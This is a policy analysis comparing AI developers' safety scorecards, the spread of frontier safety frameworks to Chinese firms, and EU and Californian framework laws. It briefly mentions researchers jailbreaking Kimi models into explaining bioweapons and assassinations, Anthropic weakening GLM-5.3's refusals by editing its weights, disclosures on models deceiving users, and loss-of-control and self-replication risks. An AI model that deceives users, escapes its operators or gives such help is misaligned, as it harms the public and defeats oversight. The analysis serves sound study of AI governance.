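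Missing results are stronger evidence against a developer if it had promised to publish them, if a model had already crossed a published limit, or if a tester's name no longer appears in the text. Only someone with access to the company can report what it tested but did not disclose, and only if they are free to publish. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed, including the leading developers, had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

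## Scorecards of disclosure and follow-through

Scorecards assess many companies on the same criteria, so they cover more of the industry than a detailed study of one company's model reports. Three of them bear on whether second-tier developers are catching up: the AI Safety Index, a study of companies' 2023 promises to the White House, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

### The AI Safety Index

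The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators cover topics such as dangerous capability evaluations, safety frameworks, user privacy, watermarks, military work and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a D 1.0, then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

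| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

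The risk assessment grade covers tests that companies ran on their flagship models, and the safety frameworks grade covers what they have promised to do. Four of the six second-tier developers did better on promises than on tests, and none did worse. That fits the prediction that text spreads before practice, but the evidence is modest because the difference was a single step each time and different reviewers may have graded the two domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also earned their D- without publishing a framework, because reviewers gave some credit for signing safety pledges and having safety teams.

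Even the leading developers got only a C+ for their tests. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship model under review. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A second-tier developer that perfectly copied the leaders' current testing would have the same gaps.

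### The same six companies over four editions

The list of graded companies grew from six in late 2024 to seven, eight and then nine, so averages over the whole list are a poor measure of change. The original six appear in every edition.

| | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
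| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Average of the leading developers | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of the other three | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Gap | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

The gap grew by about two-thirds, mostly between the first two editions. It should have narrowed if safety practices were spreading quickly. Comparisons from summer 2025 onwards are more reliable, because the institute kept 32 of that edition's 34 indicators for the winter edition and all 35 of the winter indicators for the following summer. Over that year the gap still grew, from 1.20 to 1.37. Counting all six second-tier companies in the latest edition would put it at 1.56, but only because two low-scoring newcomers and DeepSeek lower the average.

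Meta kept pace with the leading developers, trailing their average by 1.02 points in 2024 and 1.00 in 2026. The overall gap widened because xAI and Z.ai ended slightly below where they had started while the leaders improved. The leaders have since stalled. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers criticised all three leaders and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

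Small movements in these scores mean little. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, without ever publishing a framework. Some of that movement may reflect changes in its conduct, since the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index noted that DeepSeek's staff had become more outspoken about severe risks. But two reviewers also joined the panel for that edition, and the institute began briefing reviewers on Chinese regulation. If a score can swing by more than half a point in six months, Meta's latest gain of 0.22 could be noise. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C almost certainly is, because its score dropped by only 0.03 points.

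### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions. A small gain in score was enough, because xAI, Z.ai and Meta had finished the winter edition within 0.07 points of one another. Still, Meta's grades rose in four of the six domains. It had published a fuller framework, with more detail on how it identifies risks and how they might lead to harm, and had run more evaluations, internally and with outsiders. It also answered the institute's survey, which it had not done in winter.

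Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The institute had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use to that domain, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Reviewers also objected that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases and that the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement. Meta's improvement is still more credible than it would be from the score alone, because the company also let METR examine its internal models that spring.

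xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and most of the fall had little to do with testing. Converting the published letters back into numbers puts about three-quarters of it in two domains: governance, where xAI went from D to F, and information sharing, where it went from C to D. It lost only one step each in risk assessment and safety frameworks. On those two domains alone xAI would rank fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

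xAI had answered the winter survey and ignored the summer one. The survey asks about whistleblowing and outside testing, so its silence probably cost it points. The reviewers did find serious faults in its testing, with one describing "gaping holes" that included no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The evidence closed a month before xAI launched Grok 4.5, whose model report has a section on that question. The F is a fair grade for a company that allowed Grok to produce sexualised images of minors, which reviewers cited, but the drop overstates how far its safety testing got worse.

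### Early and late signers of the White House pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

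The July signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. (The eight September scores listed in the study average 42.9%, but the overall average is consistent with 44.6%, so one of the eight is probably a misprint.) Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so time does not explain the difference. The September pledge should have been harder to avoid, because it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, while the July pledge covered only models more powerful than any yet released.

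Signing early probably made little difference in itself. Six of the seven July signers later became members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, about the same as the weaker September signers. Forum members averaged 74.4% and everyone else 40.7%.

Some of that gap comes from the choice of companies. Palantir, Salesforce and Adobe do not build frontier models, and some of the pledges barely apply to them. A fairer comparison is between Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which averaged 68.9%, and the four non-members that later signed the Seoul Commitments (IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Inflection), which averaged 45.9%. This is better evidence of a difference between members and non-members than the record of who published a framework, but it is still weak evidence that the Forum caused the difference. Companies earned one indicator, worth 3.3 points, largely by belonging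 to the Forum, and the Forum's entry requirements would produce some gap even if membership had no effect. Apple and Nvidia are as big as the second-tier members and scored far lower, so size alone does not explain the gap.

Second-tier developers did worse on the indicators closest to dangerous capability evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models against every type of risk that the pledge named, and only they had agreements giving a government body direct access to their models, so no second-tier developer earned either point.

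Protecting model weights had one of the lowest average scores, at 17%. The study also gives an average of 22.9%, but that figure is inconsistent with its own scores. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. A zero means only that a company published nothing that proved its security. Careful companies have reasons to keep their protections private, so the scores cannot show whether companies neglect them. The watermarking score, by contrast, was inflated because companies that make no images or audio got full marks.

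### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the widest scope of the three and the least to do with severe risk. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, including the sources of their training data, their water use and the terms on which they sell their models. Only a handful of the indicators concern matters that a safety framework would cover, such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, its safety tests and the outsiders who ran them.

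The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is partly because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which scored well. But most of the companies graded in both years lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions could explain a general fall, but not why Meta and Mistral lost so much more than the others. Among the companies graded in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

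The companies fell into three groups by score. IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. All five Forum members on the list were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain nothing from a very good one. Among the five, Amazon and Google made very similar disclosures, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. The similarity between Amazon and Google fits the signs that Amazon borrowed wording from Google DeepMind's framework, though two cloud providers could easily disclose similar things without copying.

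The 2024 edition is evidence that grading can change what companies publish. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and each company graded in both years disclosed new information, on an average of about 17 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58. But the effect did not always last. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and left out all three in 2025. Many companies disclosed less about the models they were already selling. Meanwhile, the number of companies with safety frameworks, which contain promises about future models, more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

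Most companies publish safety evaluations, but few give enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and none adequately discloses how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Benchmark scores, including those xAI reported for Grok 4 and those from the leading developers, may therefore overstate ability.

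### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

The G7 drew up its own code of conduct for advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The code has eleven commitments and a voluntary reporting scheme. Companies signed the White House pledges but not this code, so filing a report is the clearest public sign that a company takes part. The Future of Life Institute counts filing as one of its ten indicators for information sharing.

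The leading developers seem to take part in the Hiroshima process more readily than the second tier. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud join international voluntary standards efforts, but it did not recommend this to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The recommendations did not name the Hiroshima process, so they are only indirect evidence about who files. Filing is also a weak test of conduct, because each company describes its own practices and chooses how much to say.

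### Where the scorecards agree and clash

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80.0% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83.3% | Middle group |
| Google | 2.01 | 76.7% | Middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 | 66.7% | Middle group |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Not graded | 66.7% | Middle group |
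| IBM | Not graded | 53.3% | Top group |
| Nvidia | Not graded | 50.0% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Not graded | 43.4% | Not graded |
| Inflection | Not graded | 36.7% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Not graded | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | Not graded | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not graded | Middle group |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | Bottom group |

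The AI Safety Index and the White House study both rank the three leading developers above Meta and show a wide gap between Forum members and most other companies. The two indexes that grade xAI and Mistral rank both companies near the bottom.

The measures conflict most sharply on IBM, which has the highest score in the history of the transparency index but never published the framework for severe risks that it promised in Seoul. The conflict is milder for Meta, whose transparency score fell sharply while its safety index score improved. Timing may explain part of this, because most of Meta's recent gain on the safety index came after the transparency researchers had finished.

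The agreement between the scorecards is also weaker evidence because they share sources and people. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and the study borrowed its method from the index.

Coverage is poor for the companies that matter most to the question of spread. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on all three lists. Seven of the twenty Seoul signatories appear on none: Magic, Naver, G42, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Future of Life Institute mostly picks companies with the strongest models, plus at least one from each of three continents. It has never graded Microsoft or Amazon, so Meta is the only second-tier Forum member on its index.

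### How much the judges and the grader matter

The White House study is the only one of the three that gives a rate of disagreement between its judges. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. Companies earned a point about 53% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed on about half. The share of agreement beyond chance is therefore

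(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than guessing. That is only moderate for yes-or-no questions with written criteria, though the researchers discussed every disagreement before settling the final score.

The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers more freedom, letting them weight the indicators as they like. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far they agreed. If three reviewers grade a domain and one changes a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score changes by about 0.06. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not to close the gap between the leading developers and the rest.

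All three scorecards give companies credit for publishing. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A large company with a policy team can therefore earn points that a small and equally careful one misses. This bias favours the leading developers and the big Forum members, so the gap in conduct may be smaller than the gap in scores.

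The institute is also an advocate. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in the release for the summer 2026 edition that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators in that domain equally, each would be worth at most 0.07 points of the overall score. The institute's concerns have more influence through the existential safety domain, where reviewers judge plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans, because it makes up a sixth of the score. But that domain does not create the gap between the leading developers and the others. Based on the published letter grades, the three leaders are about 1.5 points ahead of Meta, xAI and Z.ai with it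 and about 1.6 ahead without it. The institute's views probably lower everyone's grades more than they change the order.

Companies have said little in public about their grades. When the first edition appeared, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not respond to requests for comment from Time, which could not reach Zhipu. The survey gives companies a private way to answer, and five of the eight used it for the winter 2025 edition and five of the nine for the next. MIT Technology Review got more replies in 2024, when it asked the seven July signers of the White House pledges what they had done to keep them. All but Inflection replied. They could point to safety testing and watermarks, but to less work on sharing information and reporting to the public.

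## Chinese developers

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so Chinese developers could learn from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind only through published documents, outside researchers or governments. The three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI, still had no safety framework when METR last checked in December 2025. Z.ai still had none in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute checked it but not the other two.

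There is little evidence that this changed later in 2026. Up to late October, headlines in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, covered a staged release by Z.ai, measures in Moonshot AI's Kimi models to curb cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance, but no company safety framework.

*AI Safety in China* pointed to the filings Z.ai and MiniMax had to prepare for investors before listing their shares as a new source on how the two companies talk about safety. Such filings are a poor substitute for a safety framework because investors want to know what could hurt the company and have little use for details such as the biology test score at which it would stop a release.

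### China's own pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's subsidiary Volcano Engine, and all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Moonshot did not sign. China's industry ministry guides the Alliance, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the pledge.

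In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Singer (2025) argued that the Seoul pledge had directly inspired the Chinese one. The organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer pointed to similar promises, sometimes in identical words, and to a precedent from 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at the Bletchley summit. He thinks a policy idea lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots.

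| | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Transparency | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable and unsuitable uses, and show how the company carries out its promises | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, fields of use, limitations and potential risks |
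| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
| Outside evaluators | Consider their results as appropriate, and explain their part, if any | No specific promise |
| Thresholds | Set and explain levels of severe risk that would be intolerable | "Proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Neither develop nor deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No promise |
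| Published framework | By the next summit | No promise |
| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls, penetration tests, and checks for tampering with training data |
| Open release | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |

The Chinese signatories made the firmer promise on organisation, because they pledged to have a named person in charge of AI safety, which a company either has or does not have. The two pledges are similar on transparency. Singer's comparison is too generous to the Chinese pledge on red-teaming. He described both groups as promising to look for severe threats, but the Chinese clause mentions neither severe threats nor weapons, so a company could keep that promise by checking that its model reasons soundly about medicine and law.

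The largest gaps are in thresholds and halting. The Chinese pledge requires signatories to define "baselines", but not to publish them or decide what they would do when a model crosses one.

Singer's claim of borrowing is still probably right. Both lists end with a promise to use AI on the great challenges facing the world or society, which has little to do with safety. Two groups drafting separately would both have thought of red-teaming, but they would be less likely to end with the same promise.

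Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. However, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul text, including the halting promise, about two months after signing the Chinese one. Either they had no objection to red lines, or they gave up very little by making foreign governments a promise that carried no penalties. Neither company has published anything since, which favours the second explanation.

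The Chinese pledge could still gain more force than the Seoul one. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same Alliance wrote recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese pledge has also moved slightly closer to the Seoul text. A July 2025 update, which five more companies signed, commits signatories to assess the risk of people abusing AI "in frontier fields", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

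### A framework for others to adopt

Also in July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that includes what the Chinese pledge left out. It sets two lines for each severe risk. When a model approaches the yellow line, the developer adds protections and oversight before going further. If the model crosses the red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

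The risks include cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators' authority. One red line in biology is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. The developer tests for this with published benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which xAI also used. Before training, it forecasts a model's abilities from the known relationship between computing power and performance. It then tests the model before release and keeps monitoring it afterwards. These risks and practices closely resemble those in the leading developers' frameworks, which is good evidence that the ideas reached Chinese researchers.

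The laboratory and Concordia AI meant the document as an example for developers to adopt, but no company is known to have done so. Its contents may have a better chance of reaching companies through official standards. *AI Safety in China* reported that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had formed an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the group wrote red lines into a national standard, companies that ignored the voluntary framework would find them harder to ignore because they came from a regulator's committee.

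### What companies disclosed about their 2026 models

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai did the most to adopt frontier safety practices. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double the score of GLM-5.3's predecessor, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

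Z.ai tested for a dangerous ability, disclosed the result and delayed an open release, as a safety framework should lead a developer to do, but it did so without publishing a framework. A Concordia AI researcher said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Some second-tier developers have a framework but no such delay on record.

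The delay is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it lasted only two weeks and because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model. A month earlier, as Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had argued that security comes from openness and not from barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). The delay may have been a response to the Chinese government as much as to Z.ai's own test results.

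Z.ai also worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. This is strong evidence of the model's abilities, and it helps defenders fix the flaws, but it does not measure whether a criminal could get the same help.

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring work only on a server that Z.ai controls, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave both out. Only the trained refusals remain, and Anthropic's researchers found that they could weaken those by editing the weights while the model kept most of its normal ability (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic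 sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the weakness applies to any model whose weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that this restriction is permanent, whereas Z.ai's was temporary.

A published framework would have made the delay easier to judge, because Z.ai could have stated in advance which test results would lead it to extend the two weeks or keep the weights private. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests could have changed the decision.

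The other large developers disclosed less. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, and it advises users of AI agents to restrict the agents' permissions and require human approval for important actions. It has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication abilities but did not publish the results.

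Alibaba disclosed more than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave, such as by deceiving users. These disclosures are useful, but a model that never deceives users could still explain how to make a pathogen. Alibaba's published governance principles cover reliability, privacy and human oversight.

Moonshot began a review after outside researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. By late October 2026, it had also limited what Kimi would do in cyberattacks. The review could lead to further changes in how Kimi behaves, but a dangerous capability evaluation should have found the biological weapons problem before release.

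### Tests by outsiders

In November 2025, CAICT reported on its own tests of fifteen programming models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to what a human uplift trial measures. According to *AI Safety in China*, the results showed that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

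However, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explained that CAICT withheld the names behind most of the results. Customers could not use the results to avoid the two riskiest models, so publishing them put little public pressure on any company. In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks and invited companies to register for that year's tests. Companies that expect bad results can choose not to register, so the average will probably make the industry look safer than it is.

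Concordia AI runs a scheme with more comparable results, testing models from fifteen developers, Chinese and Western, for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* justifies the scheme on the grounds that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and nobody independent verifies them. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. These findings cover the whole group, so they do not show whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards than equally capable American ones.

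### Empty words, state rules or private tests

The simplest explanation of the Chinese record is that companies adopted the vocabulary of frontier safety but little else. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a comparison of more than 40 policy documents, which found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. This explanation fits MiniMax and 01.AI best, though mainly because so little is known about either, and it fits Z.ai less well after August 2026.

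Another possibility is that Chinese companies adopt safety practices because the state requires them to. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Until recently, Western developers could publish safety frameworks without answering to a regulator. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. On this view, asking Z.ai for a voluntary framework means asking it to promise what the law already requires.

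Chinese regulators' checks could miss a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent. To pass, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, mostly about content, discrimination and reliability of service. *AI Safety in China* concludes that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, and reports that the revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 created no new binding duties for developers.

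Chinese officials have begun to discuss severe AI risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a preface on automated cyberattacks and on AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. Earlier editions were not binding. President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control of AI in a public speech in July 2026, apparently for the first time, though DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautioned that he may not have used the term as AI safety researchers do. CAICT has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks such a loss is unlikely in the near term.

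Officials have so far not stopped the release of the most capable open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* inferred from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. Regulators may have examined the models for dangerous abilities and found the risk acceptable, or they may never have looked. State oversight explains why Chinese companies feel less need to publish frameworks, but it does not serve the same purpose as a framework.

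Chinese companies may also test in private. The best evidence is DeepSeek's unpublished evaluations, and Z.ai must have had some way to measure hacking skill before it decided to delay GLM-5.3. But people the Asia Society's contributors met in Shanghai blamed thin safety testing on a shortage of computing power, which suggests that many laboratories have few unpublished results. American export controls on chips would then also be holding back safety work, although multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge need very little computing power.

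Chinese scholars have mostly asked for firmer rules. Researchers at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities and colleagues abroad argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that regulators should require safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk. They say a framework fits the first two stages of China's existing emergency system, prevention and early warning, so officials could present it as an extension of Chinese practice. An article in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba praised the current rules as friendly to innovation but called for a single AI law to make them clearer.

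Western scorecards can also be criticized for rewarding Western forms of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's index has indicators for the Seoul Commitments and the European code, but none for the Chinese pledge of 2024. Alibaba and DeepSeek could keep all their promises in China without improving their scores on those indicators.

The institute has tried to correct for this by briefing its reviewers on Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The correction may have helped the Chinese companies, since the institute says their ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under and not their own safety leadership. The objection also doesn't apply to the missing frameworks, because Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI had themselves promised to publish them. Western bias can't explain Concordia AI's count of three developers in thirteen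 either, because Concordia AI is based in Beijing and co-wrote the framework that Chinese companies have yet to adopt.

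## How frameworks changed under legal duties and competition

Developers have often rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic alone issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Comparing one company's versions avoids many of the differences between companies that make comparisons of Forum members with outsiders uncertain. During this period, the European Union and California began to require frameworks by law, and several companies began to cite their rivals as a reason for promising less.

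### What European and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later. A company can show compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

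Under the safety chapter, a signatory of the Code writes a framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office. The rules on thresholds are more specific than those in the Seoul text. As METR quotes them, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability for each risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company therefore cannot keep using a framework once its models have reached every tier in it. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

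California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework rules apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. These companies must write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, use of outside assessors, and handling of risks from models that only its own staff use.

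| | EU AI Act and the Code's safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | The company describes its own |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office gets the full text, the public at most a summary | Everyone, apart from redactions |
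| Revisions | The AI Office gets the new text | The company publishes major changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| Stopping | The company proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | No duty to stop |

Neither law limits how dangerous a model may be, so each company still sets its own limits. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. Since a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little and to write "may" instead of "will".

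METR, which first proposed safety frameworks, revised its sample framework in November 2025 to take account of SB 53 and marked which passages came from which law. The new edition added sections on internal-use risk reports and on keeping a log of changes. METR warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels and that it would not recommend the text if the laws did not exist, so it regards legal compliance as well short of safety.

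### Which second-tier developers the laws cover

The European limit is one-tenth of California's and has no revenue test, so it covers more companies. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which put it over the European limit in 2024. The Act also applies to companies based outside Europe if they offer their models there, and releasing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. A Chinese developer could therefore have duties under the Act without signing anything.

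SB 53 almost certainly covers xAI and very probably covers Meta. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have far more revenue than the law's threshold, but its framework rules apply to them only if they have trained a large enough model, and companies rarely publish how much compute they use in training. Cohere and Magic probably have too little revenue. Naver has enough but has probably not trained a model that large. Several of the nine second-tier developers that published frameworks after Seoul may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to publish one.

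Signing the Code was a separate choice. By August 2025 Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral had signed all of it, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta publicly refused, and Nvidia was not on the Commission's list.

### Revisions set against the legal dates

| Developer | Position on the EU Code | Coverage by SB 53 | Revisions since the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Almost certain | August 2025, December 2025, June 2026 |
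| Meta | Refused | Very probable | April 2026 |
| Amazon | Signed | Depends on undisclosed computing power | None that Stelling and colleagues recorded |
| Microsoft | Signed | Depends on undisclosed computing power | None that Stelling and colleagues recorded |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Depends on undisclosed computing power | None that Stelling and colleagues recorded |

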